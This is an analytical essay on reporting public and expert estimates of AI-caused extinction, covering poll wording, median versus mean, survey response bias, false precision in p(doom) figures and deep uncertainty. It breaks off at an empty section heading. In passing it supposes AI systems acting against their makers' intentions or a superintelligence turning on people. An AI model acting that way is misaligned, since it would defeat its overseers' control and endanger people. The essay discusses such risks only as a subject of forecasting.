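People's rankings seem steadier than their percentages. In April 2023, 4 percent of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. YouGov's respondents also put nuclear weapons first on a differently designed question. People can rank causes without knowing what 2 percent means, but their rankings depend on which causes are listed, and the 2023 result may well be out of date.

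Polls can track changes in opinion even if their numbers aren't meaningful on their own, provided that each poll asks the same question in the same way. YouGov has the best series for this. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 percent were very (19 percent) or somewhat (27 percent) concerned. The share was 43 percent when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, and 36 percent in a late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes. So concern fell for a while after the first wave of warnings, a decline that comparing only 2023 with 2026 would miss.

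Since 2023 the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed, from 45 to 44 percent. This is fairly good evidence that liberals have become more concerned, but the answers don't show whether they now think extinction more probable, find it more frightening or have started to treat AI as a political issue. YouGov's March 2026 poll doesn't belong in the series because it asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, and the 41 percent who were concerned may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

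Comparisons between different pollsters are much weaker. Quinnipiac's 73 percent in September 2026 is twice YouGov's 36 percent from late 2024, but Quinnipiac asked about a threat that "could potentially" arise, which is easier to be concerned about than one that "will" end the human race, as YouGov put it. The rise from a median of 2 percent among graduates in 2022 to 15 percent among all adults in 2023 also does not show that the launch of ChatGPT between the two surveys frightened people. The graduates had also estimated the chance of extinction from every cause, which may have led them to keep AI's share small.

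## Reporting a wide and skewed range of expert estimates

Suppose a journalist asks ten experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction this century. They answer 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent. The median is 5 percent, the mean is 18.3 percent, and four of the ten say at least 10 percent. The journalist could truthfully use any of these headlines:

- Typical expert sees a 5 percent chance of extinction from AI
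- Experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 18 percent on average
- Four in ten experts see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI

Someone who read only the "5 percent" headline would think experts were much less worried than someone who read only the "18 percent" headline would. The two figures differ because the answers are skewed. Most are close to zero and a few are far higher, and since nobody can answer less than zero, no low answer can offset the answer of 90 percent. Real surveys of AI experts are usually skewed in the same way.

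### What each summary leaves out

The median does not depend on how far the other answers are from the middle. If the expert who said 90 had said 11, it would still be 5. Joke answers and typing errors therefore have little effect on it, but reporting only the median also leaves out that one of the ten experts thinks extinction is nearly certain.

The mean uses every answer, but the high ones dominate it. The 50 and the 90 contribute 14 of the 18.3 points, and without the 90 the mean would be 10.3. Very low answers hardly affect it. If the expert who said 0.1 percent had said one in a billion, the mean would still round to 18.3. Even so, a listener who trusts all ten experts equally, and has no idea which of them is right, could reasonably adopt the mean, rather than the median, as their own probability. The median better describes what a typical expert thinks.

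The share of experts above a threshold depends on where the journalist sets the threshold. Four in ten experts put the risk at 10 percent or more, but only three in ten put it above 10 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change of wording can include or exclude many experts. The same answers would also support the headline "Six in ten experts put the risk below 10 percent".

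Any single figure can mislead when experts fall into two camps. If five experts say 1 percent and five say 50 percent, the median and the mean are both 25.5 percent, which none of them believes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The camps overlapped somewhat, however. Of those surveyed, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

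### Averaging the odds

Some forecasters want very low estimates to count for as much as very high ones, so they take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1, and a 1 percent chance is odds of 1/99. To combine these two estimates, a forecaster multiplies the odds and takes the square root, which gives odds of about 0.1, or a probability of about 9 percent. The ordinary mean of the two probabilities is 25.5 percent. With ten experts, the forecaster multiplies all ten odds and takes the tenth root. Under this method, cutting an estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent changes the combined odds by about the same factor as raising one from 50 to 91 percent.

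The method fails when an expert answers zero percent. Because it multiplies the experts' odds together, a single zero makes the combined estimate zero, even if the other nine experts all said 90 percent. An answer of 100 percent causes the opposite problem, because its odds are infinite.

A forecaster could leave the zero out, which gives a combined estimate of 7.5 percent for the ten invented experts but discards the most sceptical person's view. The forecaster could instead replace the zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Using 0.01 percent gives a combined estimate of 4 percent, one in a million gives 2.5 percent, and one in a trillion gives 0.65 percent. The expert who wrote zero may not have had any of these numbers in mind.

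There is no neutral way to combine such answers. Analysts who combine forecasts of dates also have to make judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, both when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves. The safest course is to show the spread of answers and name the method behind any single figure.

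### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The expert figures that journalists quote most often come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in October 2023. The group invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 people took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results, and a revised version appeared in a journal in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025).

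Each participant who reached the extinction question got one of three wordings at random. All three concerned the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in their description of the cause or the deadline.

| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
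| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are two to three times the medians, as one would expect from skewed answers. When the question asked about future AI advances with no deadline, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The median was 5 percent, but at least a quarter of the people who answered this question must have said 19 percent or more.

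The wording about losing control produced the highest answers, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all routes together. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large difference between the means. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine, or perhaps some people assumed that control would be lost and estimated only the probability of extinction after that.

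Nearly everyone also answered a broader question. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent. The assumption about machines should have raised the estimates, if anything, but having to divide 100 percent among five outcomes may have lowered them.

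The survey is three years old, and its participants answered before most of the recent progress in AI. AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024 but a year later still described the results as "coming soon".

### The people who didn't answer

AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses, and 15 percent of the recipients took part. That is fairly normal for a large survey of specialists, but a low response rate can distort the results if those who reply hold different opinions from those who don't. If researchers who would answer 5 percent or more were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, they would make up half of the participants even if they were only a third of all researchers.

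Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people had little reason to accept or decline because of their views on extinction. Participants received $50, which should have attracted some who didn't care about the subject. Sceptics also didn't quit when they saw the questions about extinction, since 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey.

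Her best evidence comes from participants who had hardly thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent, so AI safety enthusiasts can't be responsible for that figure. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9 percent, either because thinking about the danger makes people more worried or because worried people think about it more.

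The researchers also compared some participants with people who had ignored the invitation. Women, people in industry and authors with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to take part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, similarly suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys tend to attract junior people with less email to answer. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome, so the shortage of senior researchers probably didn't change the result much.

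None of this proves that the other 85 percent would have answered in the same way. It does make a large bias unlikely.

### Whether "5 percent" meant 5 percent

Another objection is that the participants meant much smaller probabilities than they wrote. Someone who thinks extinction has a one in a million chance may feel obliged to enter a whole number. College graduates greatly lowered their estimates when they were shown examples of rare events and then asked for odds.

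AI Impacts replies that a person rounding one in a million to a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many participants also gave 10 percent or more, and they are unlikely to have all meant tiny probabilities. If examples of rare events made people's estimates more realistic, those who had thought most about the danger should have given lower answers than the rest, but they did not.

AI researchers are presumably less likely than the public to write "5 percent" just to mean "low". But their answers still changed with the wording of the question, so the difference between 5 and 10 percent shouldn't carry much weight.

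Other critics object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He complained that some questions required people to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not all researchers expect. The question with five outcomes does require this assumption, but the three wordings about extinction do not. Tim van Erven, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without explaining how it would happen. Adding an explanation might not have lowered the estimates, since the wording that mentioned a loss of control got the highest ones.

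Dietterich also doubted that most participants had done a careful risk analysis. Grace largely accepts this and calls the answers rough estimates. She defends the survey by pointing out that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey is good evidence against that claim, but much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is.

### Experts of different kinds

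The median depends greatly on which experts answer. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, which asked only about extinction, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risks surveyed people due to attend, most of them prominent in AI safety. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. An audience at Harvard University gave even higher estimates, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

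| Group | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts in the same tournament (2022) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Published AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders (2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
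| Audience before a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The estimates also concern different events. The question for the safety leaders didn't mention AI, and one of them was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. The statement "AI safety leaders see a 25 percent chance that AI kills everyone" would therefore be wrong about both the cause and the outcome.

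People who consider the danger negligible rarely work on preventing it, so a summit on existential risk tends to produce high estimates. Those estimates may still be right, since some attendees presumably chose the field because the arguments convinced them. But their median can't represent the opinion of AI experts in general. Even within this group, answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine of the 59 said 70 percent or more.

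The tournament's medians are also less exact than they look. Grace and colleagues quote a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent for the AI experts and 0.10 to 0.75 percent for the superforecasters. These intervals show how much each median might have changed with a different sample of similar people, not the range of individual estimates, which was much wider. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

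Combining the two groups into one "expert estimate" would be a mistake. The tournament had about three times as many superforecasters as AI experts because the organizers recruited more of them, so a joint median would mostly reflect the superforecasters' views. Whether a record of accurate forecasts or knowledge of AI deserves more trust is debatable, and the size of each group is not evidence either way.

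### Why "3 percent of researchers" is not a probability

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. About 3 percent named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) and misinformation (9 percent).

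The figure is a share of people, and its match with the 3 percent median from the tournament's AI experts is a coincidence. If 3 percent of homeowners named fire as their greatest worry about their house, that would not mean 3 percent of houses will burn down. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may still worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening. Researchers, like the public, can also worry a great deal about something they think is unlikely.

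The result is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since nearly half of researchers could put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more while hardly any named it as their main worry. The 3 percent figure also doesn't include everyone whose main worry was advanced AI. Alignment and control accounted for 4 percent of answers and disempowerment for 1 percent, though these shares may overlap because the team could put one answer into several categories.

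An open question has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents or requiring a number from those who have none. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys of probabilities hide the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion. A median reported alone certainly does, but so does a question that allows only one worry, because people with several serious concerns have to leave out all but one.

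The London survey also had a lower response rate. The team emailed 99,516 authors and reports a rate of 7.6 percent, but that includes people who started the survey without finishing it. Only 5.3 percent finished, and the final data covers 4.3 percent. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, so their opinions were already over a year old when the survey was published in 2026.

### How headlines get the results wrong

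According to Scientific American, when the AI Impacts results appeared in January 2024, headlines announced that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. This wording makes the median sound like an agreed estimate, though nearly half of the participants gave 10 percent or more. It also reduces "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction alone. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the 5 percent is for literal extinction, and thinks the share may be low.

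Scientific American's headline, "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", errs in the other direction by overstating the case against the survey. The line beneath it says only that the survey "may have been biased". The article gives reasons to suspect bias, but no evidence that an unbiased survey would have produced lower estimates.

IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls 5 percent the "mean prediction", even for the wording with a 100-year limit, where the mean was 14.4 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* correctly calls 14.4 percent a mean, but describes it as "extinction risk" and leaves out the median. Somebody who read both would think researchers had given two very different answers to the same question.

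In the preprint on their own survey, Grace and colleagues are inconsistent, describing the same shares of respondents as giving "at least a 10% chance" in some places and "greater than 10%" in others. Only "at least" can be right for the question that mentions losing control, because the median answer was exactly 10 percent. If 51 percent of respondents had given more than 10 percent, the median would have been higher.

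Karanam sorted most of the answers to the London survey and wrote about it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Her headline continues, "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked about people's greatest worry, so it can't show that the other 97 percent are unconcerned about the existential threat. In the article itself, Karanam is more careful and mentions the larger group who worried about control.

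The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to predict what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average prediction was 23 percent, which the institute's report on the panel mistakenly presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel.

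### Reporting one survey well

A single sentence can report the estimates accurately if it includes the threshold and the condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, given AI that can outperform humans on all tasks. This is correct but omits what the other 62 percent thought, and people proposing a treaty have an obvious reason to prefer the alarming end of the range.

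With room for a paragraph, a journalist could describe the middle and both ends. The mean is the easiest figure to leave out, because most readers would take it for the typical answer. A fair report of the same question might read:

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts emailed about 18,500 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 15 percent took part. The survey asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that the long-run result will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5 percent, but answers varied widely. About 42 percent of respondents gave a chance below 5 percent, 38 percent gave 10 percent or more, and one in ten gave 25 percent or more. These are rough personal estimates, and the researchers who didn't take part may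 see things differently.

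## Exact-seeming numbers and the speaker's credibility

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. People can do it by accident. Suppose someone guesses a 23 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 12 percent chance that it then kills everyone. Multiplying the two gives 2.76 percent. Both guesses could easily be off by half, and multiplying them doesn't make them more accurate, but a listener who hears only "2.76 percent" will probably assume it came from a model with a lot of data.

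Taken literally, an estimate of "2.76 percent" for the risk of extinction implies that the speaker has a reason to prefer that figure to 2.7 or 2.8, and nobody has such a reason. Saying "10 percent" implies much less precision, because people usually treat round numbers as approximate, and the speaker might as easily have said 8 or 15.

Hubinger's "over 10 percent" sounds even more cautious, but it rules out 3 percent and sets no upper limit, so it fits both 11 and 90 percent. Hubinger had earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80 percent, according to Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. The two figures don't contradict each other, since existential risk covers more than everybody dying within ten years, but few people who read "over 10 percent" would have guessed that he had ever said 80.

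A speaker who says "somewhere between 1 and 50 percent" admits the most ignorance, but the listener can't tell what the two ends mean. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, said he oscillated between 5 and 50 percent, which suggests that his opinion kept changing. Another speaker might use such a range to report the spread of opinion among colleagues, or to mean that no figure inside it is better than any other. A range of 1 to 50 percent also excludes 0.1 percent, an estimate that plenty of people would defend.

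Rounding can also mislead. A commenter on *Confidence confusion*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that someone whose best estimate is 31.5 percent can mislead people about their confidence by saying 31.5, or about the estimate itself by saying 30. For extinction, rounding is usually the better choice, because nobody's estimate is accurate to within 1.5 points. The choice is harder near zero, where rounding 0.4 percent to the nearest whole number makes a small risk look like none.

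### The complaint against "10 percent"

Within weeks of Hubinger's post, several writers argued that he should not have given a number at all. The clearest version is by a software engineer, Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a specialist states a probability, listeners assume that expertise and evidence produced it.
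2. No data, tested model or established method produced this one.
3. So the number misleads the public about how much anybody knows.

Gold concludes that people who work at AI companies should explain the dangers and leave out the percentages.

The claim about listeners is plausible. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, notes that most probabilities people read come from rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, all of which follow a known procedure. He imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05 percent chance of going bust, and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. But neither writer cites an experiment, and the speaker's job probably has a large effect of its own. If the head of alignment science at Anthropic said "AI may well kill us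 all", it would still sound like an expert finding, even without a number to suggest a calculation.

Most defenders of p(doom) accept that there is no established method for estimating it. Gold contrasts it with COVID, where epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". The lack of a method doesn't make the number arbitrary, and Gold grants that such probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs. People also disagree about whether anyone can defend a probability of extinction at all.

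The conclusion is the weakest part, because a speaker can say that a number is a guess. Hubinger partly did so by writing "I personally think". That qualifier may not be enough for readers who don't know how people in his field use probabilities, and anyone repeating the figure can leave it out.

Bryan Cantrill, an engineer whose company builds computers, has a different complaint. In *The contagion of fear* (2026), on his blog The Observation Deck, he admits that when he was a student, he and some friends burst into a computer room and announced, as a prank, that a virus was spreading. People panicked and lost their work, and some refused to believe the students when they tried to take it back. He concludes that because the public has to trust experts, experts must be most careful when raising an alarm. He also thinks the number of frightened experts becomes a kind of evidence, although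 many of them caught the fear from each other. He is objecting to the claim itself, and his objection would apply just as much to a warning without a number, so it doesn't support Gold's advice to keep the warning and drop the percentage.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what a P(doom) estimate is for and lists several uses of forecasts, including small talk, attention, reputation and better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with decisions. Harford retells the story of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the probability of AI catastrophe was 10 percent would not know from that figure which AI systems to restrict.

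### Reasons to give a number anyway

Leaving the number out can mislead people too. In 1961 America's Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to show the harm that vague language can do.

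A vague warning is also hard to check. Harford himself makes this point with an invented prophecy that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which includes no definition of a currency crisis and no deadline. People can at least compare a number with the speaker's other numbers. Wright could compare Hubinger's 10 percent with his earlier 80 percent only because both were numbers.

*In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, concedes that people mean different things by the term and copy each other's figures. It still argues that when a member of the public asks how likely AI is to kill everyone, an honest answer is useful because the natural next question is "why?" Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the chance isn't zero but that he has "never known how to put an exact number" on it. That may be honest, but it leaves the listener unable to tell whether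 he means one in a million or one in three.

Valentine sympathizes with both sides and goes through the alternatives:

- The speaker can explain that no good models exist and that 20 percent is a forced guess, but the explanation rarely survives quotation.
- "A small but serious chance" loses the estimate.
- A survey median is accurate but isn't the speaker's own view.
- Declining to answer while calling the risk "way too high" conveys very little.

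The explanation seems the best of these, and a short version such as "my guess is 20 percent" would be harder to cut.

### Whether finer numbers are more accurate

Friedman and colleagues provide the main evidence that numerical probabilities can be informative even when nobody can calculate them. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made about world politics between 2011 and 2015, on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category, as if the forecaster had used words, and measured how much this reduced their accuracy.

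Their measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 60 percent chance scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if it occurs and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table gives the median increase in error across the questions.

| Forecasters | Rounded to seven official phrases | Rounded to three levels | Rounded to two levels |
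|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding increased the superforecasters' errors by a large percentage partly because those errors were so small to begin with. But it made every group less accurate, including the untrained one, which is evidence against the view that numerical forecasts of complicated events carry no information.

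The study does not justify a figure as precise as "2.76 percent". About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5, and the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability. The results are also mixed at the bottom of the scale, where many extinction estimates lie. When the researchers rounded everything below about 14 percent to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' median error rose by 32 percent. Among all forecasters, the average error rose by 3.4 percent but the median fell slightly, so treating 1 percent and 12 percent as the same did not reduce the group's accuracy on a typical question.

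It is doubtful whether the result extends to events decades away. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot describe forecasts over several years. The benefit of precision held across the time spans they studied. It was larger for people who had answered more questions or taken an hour's training, but people who forecast extinction never get a result to learn from.

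AI may be hard to forecast even over short periods. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same in 18 months of more recent predictions. Friedman and colleagues' results are still a good reason to want numerical forecasts of what AI will do next year, but they are weak evidence that anyone can tell a 5 percent chance of extinction from a 10 percent one.

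### How listeners judge precise speakers

Exact figures make people sound more confident. In an experiment by the psychologists Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), participants saw answers such as "2,611 miles" or "2,600 miles" and judged the people who gave more exact answers to be more confident. In a second experiment, 163 people played a price-guessing game for money. They heard suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from audience members, and when they chose whose advice to take in later rounds, they preferred the more exact advisers (InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes both experiments). The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans could exploit this.

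Listeners have some reason to treat a precise number as a sign that the speaker is well informed. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that the precision gave information about their confidence beyond what they stated. But precision can mislead listeners when the extra digits come from a calculator.

Too much precision may also backfire. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that a precise figure can lose its advantage if listeners think the precision is unwarranted. *Context, precision, and social perception* compared speakers who described the same trip as taking "forty-nine", "fifty" or "around fifty" minutes, and found that the impression they made depended on the situation. An estimate of a 2.76 percent chance of extinction might impress some people and seem ridiculous to others.

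These experiments support Gold only indirectly, because they compare exact numbers with round ones, whereas he objects to any number. If anything, they suggest that "10 percent" sounds less confident than "11 percent". A direct test would compare "10 percent" with "a real chance", from the same speaker, by asking listeners what evidence they thought the speaker had for each.

Speakers might avoid ranges and caveats for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. Its five experiments, one of them run on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people, who read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming with or without a statement of uncertainty. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty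 was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that mentioning uncertainty without saying how much there was lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did. Such vague mentions lowered trust in the source in one study but not in the other. The researchers advise against general statements such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

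This favours "between 1 and 50 percent" over "10 percent, but it's very uncertain". But these experiments are only weak evidence about how people respond to estimates of extinction risk, because they used measured statistics, and most published ranges are far narrower than 1 to 50 percent. A range that wide might make listeners wonder why the speaker gave an estimate at all.

People also tend to reward confident advisers who turn out right and punish those who turn out wrong. *Cultivating credibility* compared forecasters who gave a low probability in words with those who gave it in numbers. When the event happened, the forecasters who had used numbers kept more credibility, presumably because "20 percent" makes clear that the event could happen. When it did not happen, those who had used words had more credibility. Only this second result, which slightly favors words, could matter for p(doom),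 because extinction would leave nobody to judge the forecaster. Both results could matter for someone who gives a 10 percent chance of a smaller disaster, since people would survive to judge the forecast.

### Forecasting losses that people can observe

Smaller disasters may also offer a way to test the numbers. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website where AI models forecast catastrophes and lesser harms. Its launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), lists four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

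At launch, AIRO put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population at 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. A few months earlier, human experts had given 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100 on a similar question. The decimals are useful for spotting changes from week to week, but they would be false precision in a headline because the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

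AIRO also forecasts smaller losses from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and Harford mentions others as low as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. He sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses, because people can observe them and might learn something about the larger risks. If these forecasts prove well calibrated, AIRO's method will have the sort of record that Gold says is missing.

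A record of smaller AI incidents would help people estimate the chance of extinction to the extent that small and vast losses have the same causes. Small earthquakes help geologists estimate the chance of large ones because both come from the same faults. A run of AI-assisted cyberattacks might help to predict a larger cyberattack, but it would reveal little about whether a superintelligence would turn on people. That could still happen in a world that had seen few incidents.

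AI forecasters are also untested on this kind of question. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting, but he says researchers still need to learn how far this success declines on less traditional questions. The models were also presumably trained on a great deal of human argument about p(doom), so their agreement with a human forecaster would not be independent confirmation.

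## Warning when no probability can be defended

Some people who want the public to worry about AI don't think anyone can justify a probability of catastrophe. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Marcus argues that a danger can be real even if nobody can estimate its probability. He points out that nobody can estimate the chance that synthetic biology will kill everyone either, but precautions against it still make sense. People who hold this view have to warn the public without a number or explain why their number is so poorly supported.

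### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, as a casino can at roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't, as when a manufacturer launches a new product. John Maynard Keynes argued the same year that some probabilities can't even be ranked against each other, let alone expressed as numbers. He later used the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example, writing that "we simply do not know" what it will be.

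In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg used two urns to show that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many of each. The player picks a colour, draws one ball from either urn and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people prefer to draw from Urn A, whichever colour they bet on.

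No probability can explain this. Someone who prefers Urn A when betting on red must think red has less than a 50 percent chance in Urn B. If they also prefer Urn A when betting on black, they must think black has less than a 50 percent chance in Urn B. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances have to add up to 100 percent. These players dislike not knowing the probability, a dislike psychologists call ambiguity aversion.

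Deep uncertainty is worse than the uncertainty about Urn B, where everyone at least agrees that there are 100 balls in two colours. With AI, experts disagree about whether the urn contains any ball marked "extinction" and what else might be in it.

Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, traces the term "deep uncertainty" to the climate scientist Stephen Schneider's 2003 testimony to the US Senate. Cooke complains that people now use the term as an excuse not to quantify. They often cite Knight, but Knight also wrote that "subjective probability" could be another name for what he called uncertainty. His work therefore gives little support to the view that nobody can give a number, though it does support the view that the number isn't a measurement.

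### The case against using extinction odds in policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, but not to academics making them or companies using them privately. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from past cases, theory or the forecaster's record.

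Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk well from past cases. Using different data might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The premise that AI lacks a good reference class is sound, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the problem is one of degree.

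Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which there are no comparable equations, but people have still built models of it. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates starts from a set of guesses and calculates a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The calculation doesn't make the guesses more reliable, and Bates himself warns that such averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

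Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the ordinary rules for scoring forecasters' records hardly penalize exaggerating rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one reports it exactly and the other never gives an answer below 1 percent. If they forecast different sets of events, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the one who reports the true probabilities had a 95 percent chance of getting the better score under a common scoring rule.

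This overstates the problem. The number is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, which makes differences in luck far larger than differences in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1 percent. There is also a simpler check. If a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecaster probably exaggerates, because that would happen only about 5 percent of the time if 1 percent were right. But even a good record on rare events might not carry over to extinction by AI, which is unlike anything a forecaster could practise on. The argument therefore rests mostly on the lack of comparable cases.

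### The Bayesian reply

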